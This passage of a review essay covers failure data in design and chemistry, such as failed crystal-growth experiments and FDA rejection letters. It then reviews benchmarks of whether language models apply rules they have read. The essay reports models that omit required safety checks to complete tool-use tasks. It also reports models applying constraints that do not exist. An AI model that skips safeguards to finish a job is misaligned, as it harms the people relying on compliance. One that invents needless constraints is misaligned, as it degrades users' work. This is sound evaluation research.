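Chemists have such failures in their notebooks but rarely publish them, according to *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) took unsuccessful attempts to grow crystals from their laboratory's archived notebooks. They added the physical and chemical properties of the ingredients and trained a model to predict whether a reaction would succeed. For organic ingredients the laboratory had not tried before, the model's recommended conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose.

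The failures were essential, because a model can't learn to predict success or failure from successes alone. But they came from experiments that chemists had thought worth trying, a limitation that Jia and colleagues later exposed by running random experiments.

More recent work trains language models on failed reactions, which are awkward to use in the usual way because they provide no correct product for the model to copy. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its answers. In a controlled dataset, the model matched or beat the best earlier results with as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many failures, or 800. They found consistent results in a larger, more realistic set of automated experiments. A large number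 of failures can therefore partly make up for a shortage of successes.

*Enhancing chemical synthesis* describes literature databases as short of low-yield reactions and generates negative examples to fill the gap. This is risky if the generator treats a combination as a failure because nobody has reported it. A model trained on those examples would then learn to predict failure for combinations that chemists don't usually try, even if they would work.

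Publishing more failures would be safer, but journals are only part of the obstacle. Lee cites Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments.

### Letters refusing a drug

Drug regulators record failures and the reasons for them. When the FDA decides it can't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the page introducing its public database, explains that a letter describes the specific deficiencies reviewers found and may recommend how to correct them. Most letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing, or bioequivalence (whether a product delivers a drug to the body in the same way as an existing one).

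Until recently, outsiders relied mostly on a company's own account of why the FDA had refused its application. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026) reports that in 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons given in the letters. According to the FDA, when it had asked for a new clinical trial, companies left this out about 40% of the time.

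In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into one database. All of them concerned products it had since approved, and most were already public, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes a more important release that September, which contained 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (IntuitionLabs, 2026), an unofficial analysis by a company that trains drug makers to use AI, covers 458 letters released by September 2026.

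The supply of letters has been unreliable. The FDA stopped releasing them in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy. It published 14 more in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. Staffing is a problem as well as law. According to Life Science Leader, former commissioner Scott Gottlieb had decided against publication because removing confidential material would take too many staff.

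RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* reports that the FDA removes confidential commercial information, trade secrets and personal information from the rejection letters it publishes. Company names stay in. The petitioner thinks the FDA removes too little, and BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes its complaint that one letter "provided a roadmap to competitors on how to achieve FDA approval". A letter that detailed would be excellent failure data, so the letters most useful to other designers are probably the ones companies most want to keep private.

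Even a complete set of letters would cover only the last part of the filter for drugs. A molecule that fails in animals or in a phase 2 trial is normally not submitted for approval, so the FDA issues no refusal letter for it.

The letters are also hard to use with a dataset of molecular strings. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* mentions gepirone, a depression drug that the FDA refused in 2002 and approved in 2023. Its string would appear among both the failures and the successes, as would that of any other refused drug later approved with the same molecule. If a letter cites a problem at the factory, adding the molecule to a list of failures would teach a model to avoid a structure that didn't cause the refusal. Researchers could sort such cases by the stated reasons, as Lee wants them to do with their own failures. A letter about harm to the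 heart could then help train a model of molecules, while one about contaminated equipment could be used to improve manufacturing.

### Causes and designs that stay missing

The method in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* assumes that valid and failed designs hardly overlap. This is reasonable for cuts that cross or tubes that don't meet, because the failure is visible in the description. But it is wrong for chairs that fall apart because of bad glue, if the glue is unrelated to their shape. Surviving and failed chairs then have the same mix of shapes, so the ratio of their distributions is 1 everywhere, and a discriminator can't learn to separate them by shape, however many failed chairs are added to the data.

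If bad glue was more common in thin-legged chairs, adding the failures would give pass rates that hold only for the old workshop, like those of the decks before anyone added ballast. Adding a column for glue would solve the problem, provided someone could still find out which glue was used in each broken chair. That is a good reason to keep the broken chairs as well as their measurements, so that the maker can go back and check.

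Some designs are never built, so they are recorded as neither successes nor failures. Suppose the maker sketched 1,000 chairs and built 300. The 210 that broke help us understand the load test, but not why the other 700 stayed on paper. The maker may have dropped those because they looked weak, because the timber cost too much, or because a similar chair had sold badly ten years earlier. Labelling them all as failures would mix these reasons together, and leaving them out would hide the part of the survival filter that acts before building.

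The three-class discriminator has no separate output for such chairs. Where the data contain neither valid nor failed designs, the formula assigns a generated design zero probability of being valid, however good the design is. A real network might do better by extrapolating, but its output would be a surrogate's prediction outside the range of the data. The maker would still have to build the chair and load it to find out whether it is valid.

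## Whether language models apply the rules and failure reports they have read

The furniture maker never built 700 of the 1,000 chairs in the sketches, so no test results exist for them. Textbooks, regulations and accident reports may still explain what was wrong with some of those designs, and a language model's training data probably includes many such texts. These texts help only if the model uses them when someone asks it to design a chair.

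### Four abilities

Consider the Quebec inquiry report, which attributes the bridge's collapse to weak latticing on its compression chords. Suppose an engineer uses a language model to design a crane with a long latticed boom. The report could influence the model's work in four ways:

- The model recalls the lesson when the engineer asks why the Quebec Bridge fell.
- It recognises that the lesson applies when the engineer shows it the boom and asks whether the design is safe.
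- It strengthens the lattice when the engineer asks for that, without making the boom too heavy or breaking some other requirement.
- It keeps the lattice strong enough when the engineer asks only for a lighter boom.

A model may have one of these abilities without the others. Only the last can supply a constraint that both the design data and the request leave out. An engineer who asks whether the lattice is strong enough has already thought of the danger. A model that correctly extracts the cause from every accident report may still repeat those causes in its next design.

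### Finding and checking rules in a rulebook

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,451 questions about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design, build and race a car. The models received either the whole rulebook or excerpts that a search program selected. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a search method that treats each page as an image, which preserves tables and layout.

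| Task | Questions | GPT-4o with the whole rulebook (2024) | GPT-5-mini with the new search (2026) | GPT-5-mini without the rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule, given its number | 1,192 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| List every rule about a subject | 30 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Check a dimension against a rule | 120 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
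| Check performance against a rule | 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

A perfect score is 1. The scores for GPT-5-mini with the new search are slightly inflated because each is the best of several variants.

Models can quote a rule almost perfectly when they are given the right page. Without the rulebook, GPT-5-mini scored below 0.08, the score for quoting a rule at random. It may still have learned a lot about what makes a racing car safe, since few engineers could recite a numbered rule word for word either. But anyone who wants a model to follow a particular set of rules should give it the text.

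Listing every rule about a subject such as suspension comes closer to recognising which rules apply, and the best score on that task is only 0.56. The test is still narrow, because Doris and colleagues compiled the correct answers from rules that contain the word, their sub-rules, and any other rules that these mention. A model therefore loses marks for listing a rule that matters to the suspension but falls outside that set.

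The compliance questions usually name the rule, so the model doesn't have to notice that the rule applies. The scores also look better than they are. Two thirds of the drawings in the dimension questions comply, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5-mini. The performance score of 0.94 is 15 correct answers out of 16.

These questions must also have a yes-or-no answer, but a real drawing may not contain enough information to decide. *BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether models withhold a verdict when they lack the information to reach one. The models must judge whether a proposed operation on a development board, a circuit board for building prototypes, stays within the manufacturer's documented limits.

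Much of the work of checking a building for compliance is interpreting the rules, and projects in Singapore have to meet requirements spread over thousands of them. In *ARCHER* (2026), experts interpret the regulations and label example buildings, and a language model then writes programs that check digital building models for compliance. This could save a lot of manual checking, but experts still do part of the work of connecting rules to buildings.

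### Designing to requirements in the request

Checking a design is usually easier than producing one. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, circuits, robots and load-bearing structures. Each task states its requirements, and a program tests the model's design against them, often by simulation. The best model, OpenAI's o3, met all the requirements in 34% of attempts. GPT-4o did so in 16%, and never for mechanical systems, although it had correctly answered 15 of the 16 performance questions about the racing car. The design tasks and the racing car questions are too different to compare directly, but a model's ability to check a rule is weak evidence that it can produce a design that follows one.

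Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on computer-aided design (CAD). They described 12 parts or assemblies in words, half by their geometry and half by what they should do. Its designs met every listed requirement in all 12 cases, and 11 were also valid solids, without defects such as surfaces that pass through each other.

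GPT-6 Astra did worse when separate parts had to fit together or when a design had to change. It modelled three sets of parts from engineering drawings, and only one set fitted together properly. Zou and colleagues also had it rebuild 11 existing models in an editable form. Six were sound enough to test by changing their dimensions, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the 11 passed every check. This matters for applying rules because an engineer who thickens a part to meet a safety rule needs the rest of the design to adjust correctly.

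The model could also check and revise its own work, which fixed some faults, left others, and sometimes made the geometry worse. The text cases each took from 23 minutes to more than three hours.

When a program can check a design, engineers don't have to rely on the model's own checks. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) connects language models to a structural simulator and a building-code checker, which the models can't influence, and feeds the results back to them. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) pairs 50 engineering briefs with programs that simulate the finished designs. Such programs are a sensible way to enforce stated rules, but they check only the requirements someone has put into them. *LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether generated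 structures are buildable and functional, warns that its scores are not proof of safety.

### Requests that leave the constraint out

Guo and colleagues used a language model to flag missing details in each task, then worked with the task's author to add them. Because they tried to state every requirement, their tasks can't show whether a model would meet an unstated one.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra provide some incidental evidence on this question. Its 12 designs from text met every listed requirement, but Zou and colleagues found gaps and missing mechanical connections that the list did not cover. People who ask for a mechanism rarely think to specify that its parts must be connected.

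Other researchers have deliberately withheld constraints, though in software rather than physical design. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned regulations on payments, medical records and smart homes into formal rules about the order of actions, such as rules that forbid a sensitive action until a check has succeeded. They generated sequences of actions that obey the rules, then removed the safety steps from the instructions. For example, a sequence that creates a user, verifies them and grants them access becomes a request to create a user and grant access. To pass, a model has to write a program that does the job and includes the missing check. Across 13 models and 240 such tasks, the larger models were better at completing the job but often prioritized completion over safety.

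These tasks still give the model a hint, because every rule refers to functions in the software's specification, and a verification function is a reminder to verify. A furniture designer starting from a blank sheet of paper has no similar reminder that upholstery burns.

*SPOC* (2026) compares stated and implicit safety constraints in robot planning tasks. The models often achieved no compliance when the constraints were implicit, and they still struggled when the constraints were stated. Even o4-mini, a strong reasoning model from 2025, reached only 28% compliance.

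### Missed constraints and imaginary ones

A model can also get the right answer without considering the constraint. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model that recommends driving may not have considered that requirement either. It might recommend driving for any errand, including buying a gift card at the car wash.

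They therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a hidden constraint applies to one version and not to the other, and the two usually differ by only a word or two. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the constrained option (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it does so when the constraint is absent. The difference,

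S = p_A − p_R,

is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the constraint, and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. These are some of the results:

| | Constrained option when needed (p_A) | Constrained option when not needed (p_R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
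| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study made more mistakes by applying an absent constraint than by missing a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, but it came fourth overall because it applied too many absent ones. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, since the researchers kept only the questions on which these same raters agreed. The ten models did not include GPT-6 Astra.

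The models missed constraints most often in questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose the option the constraint required in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

A model that scores high on single constraints can produce designs that have a good chance of failing. Suppose a chair has to meet 20 unstated constraints, and a model meets each one independently at the rates above. A model with a rate of 0.99 would meet all 20 in 82% of its chairs, while one with a rate of 0.92 would do so in 19%. If 20 other constraints did not apply to the chair, a model with a p_R of 0.12 would wrongly apply about two of them, and one with a p_R of 0.31 about six. Real constraints are not independent, and most are harder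 to spot than a heavy couch, so these figures only illustrate how errors add up.

If a model wrongly applies a constraint when suggesting tests, it does little harm, because the furniture maker only runs one unnecessary test. It does more harm if it makes the design itself and thickens legs that were already strong enough, because the mistake may go unnoticed.

### A constraint that works like a price

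Li, Zhang and colleagues also examined how constraints affect a model's choice. They used seven models whose exact probabilities they could read and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close.

If a model treated the car's presence as essential, it would recommend driving at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The constraint only made walking less attractive by a roughly constant amount. In simplified form,

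log-odds of walking = appeal of walking at that distance − penalty from the constraint.

If the penalty is 5 and the appeal of walking is 2, the log-odds are −3 and the model recommends walking about 5% of the time. Raising the appeal to 8 makes the log-odds 3, and the model recommends walking about 95% of the time. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking.

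If models treat engineering rules in the same way, this is a serious weakness when an optimiser is looking for large savings. A model might keep the side rails on a chair when removing them would save 100 grams but drop them to save a kilogram, though the rule should exclude the chair without rails in both cases. The experiment covers simple errands and open-weight models that are not the strongest available, so this possibility still needs testing. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied prices or the distance a heavy purchase had to be carried, the penalty was large enough for most models to answer correctly at every value.

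### Why a model may leave a rule unused

One explanation is that the model has learned the relevant fact but the request doesn't prompt the model to use it. For example, a model more easily recalls that a car must be at the car wash when asked where the car has to be during a wash than when the question seems to be about distance. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) links this to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of working out which unstated facts matter to an action.

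Stating the constraint helps the models that tend to miss it. In CORE-100, adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause of the same length. For most of the other models, which missed few constraints, it added at most seven points.

The form of the request also matters. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a template for structured reasoning raised one model's success on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same template produced the right answer in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the template was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, success fell to 0% in one version and 30% in another, with 20 trials each. The model evidently had the necessary information, but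 the surrounding text affected whether it used it. This is worrying for engineering, where a request may come with many pages of specifications, although both studies tested only one question, and a famous one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the unused information inside two open-weight models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the constraint applied to the question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then recorded each model's activity on a question that stated the constraint, and copied part of that activity into a run on the version that didn't state it. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

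They conclude that the models fail to use knowledge they have, but the probe is weaker evidence for this than its accuracy suggests. The questions come from an earlier benchmark, HOB, and the versions with and without the constraint often differ in other ways. When Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of HOB's pairs, only four were close enough to meet the CORE-100 standard. The probe could therefore have learned to detect differences in wording, which would also explain why copying the activity did nothing in GPT-OSS-20B. The result for Qwen3-14B is more convincing, because changing the internal activity changed the answer.

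Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompts as remedies on four models, including one that told the model to list the necessary conditions before answering. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved S, by 0.04. With GPT-5.4, listing conditions left the number of missed constraints almost unchanged and led the model to apply more constraints that were absent. Li, Krishnan and Padman also found that prompts made models apply absent constraints, but the effect was far larger. Their looser pairs may partly explain the difference, and grading can also matter. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told an automatic grader about the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the cases where the constraint was absent.

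A model's list of rules may also be a poor guide to which rules it will follow. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) examined five artificial constraints on recipes in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The model followed the constraints when writing recipes and could answer direct questions about them, but failed to list them on request. An engineer checking whether a model will respect a rule should therefore look at its designs as well as its answers. The paper examined only one old model and harmless constraints, and the model may have left out some forbidden ingredients because they didn't suit the dish.

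Models may also fail to apply a rule because it assumes a familiar class of design. The 1881 wind rules, for example, made an exception for very long spans, so a model has to classify the bridge before it can apply them. Unfamiliarity can't explain the car-wash failures, because car washes are familiar, but it could cause further failures with new designs.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind when Zou and colleagues gave it neither a list of possible answers nor web search. It identified a quick-disconnect coupling, which joins and separates fluid lines, as a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. The coupling contains a valve mechanism, and the model mistook that mechanism's function for that of the whole assembly. A model that did this in a design review might recall the rules for check valves perfectly but never consider those for couplings. With a list of possible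 answers and web search, GPT-6 Astra classified all 12 parts in the main test correctly. Neither that test nor CORE-100 applies the same rule to both familiar and unfamiliar designs, so they don't show how often this problem occurs.

### Passing a rule to a separate generator

A language model may also work with a separate generator trained on shapes or molecules, or choose from a catalogue that someone else compiled. Any rule it has learned from texts then has to be expressed in terms of the generator's design representation or the catalogue's columns.

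*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes a language model that chose components directly from catalogues for a quadcopter and a line-following robot, producing 15 designs for each. It often picked promising parts, but it did not reliably meet all the requirements together. One difficulty was continuous power, the power a motor can sustain without overheating. A model without that figure could use the peak power instead, but a motor that delivers 200 watts for a few seconds may burn out if it has to do so for a whole flight. Even a model that has learned this distinction from textbooks can't apply it if the catalogue lists only peak power. It would have to look for the missing figure elsewhere or ask someone to measure it.

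A generator can impose the same limit. Suppose a language model that has learned about Tacoma Narrows steers a generator trained on the earlier deck dataset, which records only whether a deck is heavy or light. The language model can explain that a deck must be stiff, but it can only steer the generator toward heavy decks, so at most 86.5% will pass if engineers build them as they always have. A better language model would not raise that limit. If the language model could also instruct the builders to make every deck stiff, 95% would pass.

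Sometimes the representation contains a property, but the generator hasn't learned to connect it with the words for it. Suppose a generator of chair shapes learned from pictures with captions such as "oak chair with side rails". A request for a chair that won't fold sideways may have little effect because no caption mentions folding, although a request for side rails could work. The language model can try to translate the risk of folding into features that the captions name, which is difficult for a chair with an unfamiliar structure. It could also have the generator produce many chairs and reject those that look likely to fold, but it would then need to judge shapes reliably.

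The same distinction applies to drugs. A language model that has read about terfenadine can run each molecular string through a surrogate model that predicts channel blocking, and reject the strings that score high. It can't steer a generator of molecular strings away from ritonavir's second crystal form, because the string doesn't record crystal form. It could still attach a note to the molecule advising chemists to search for other crystal forms before they choose a capsule.
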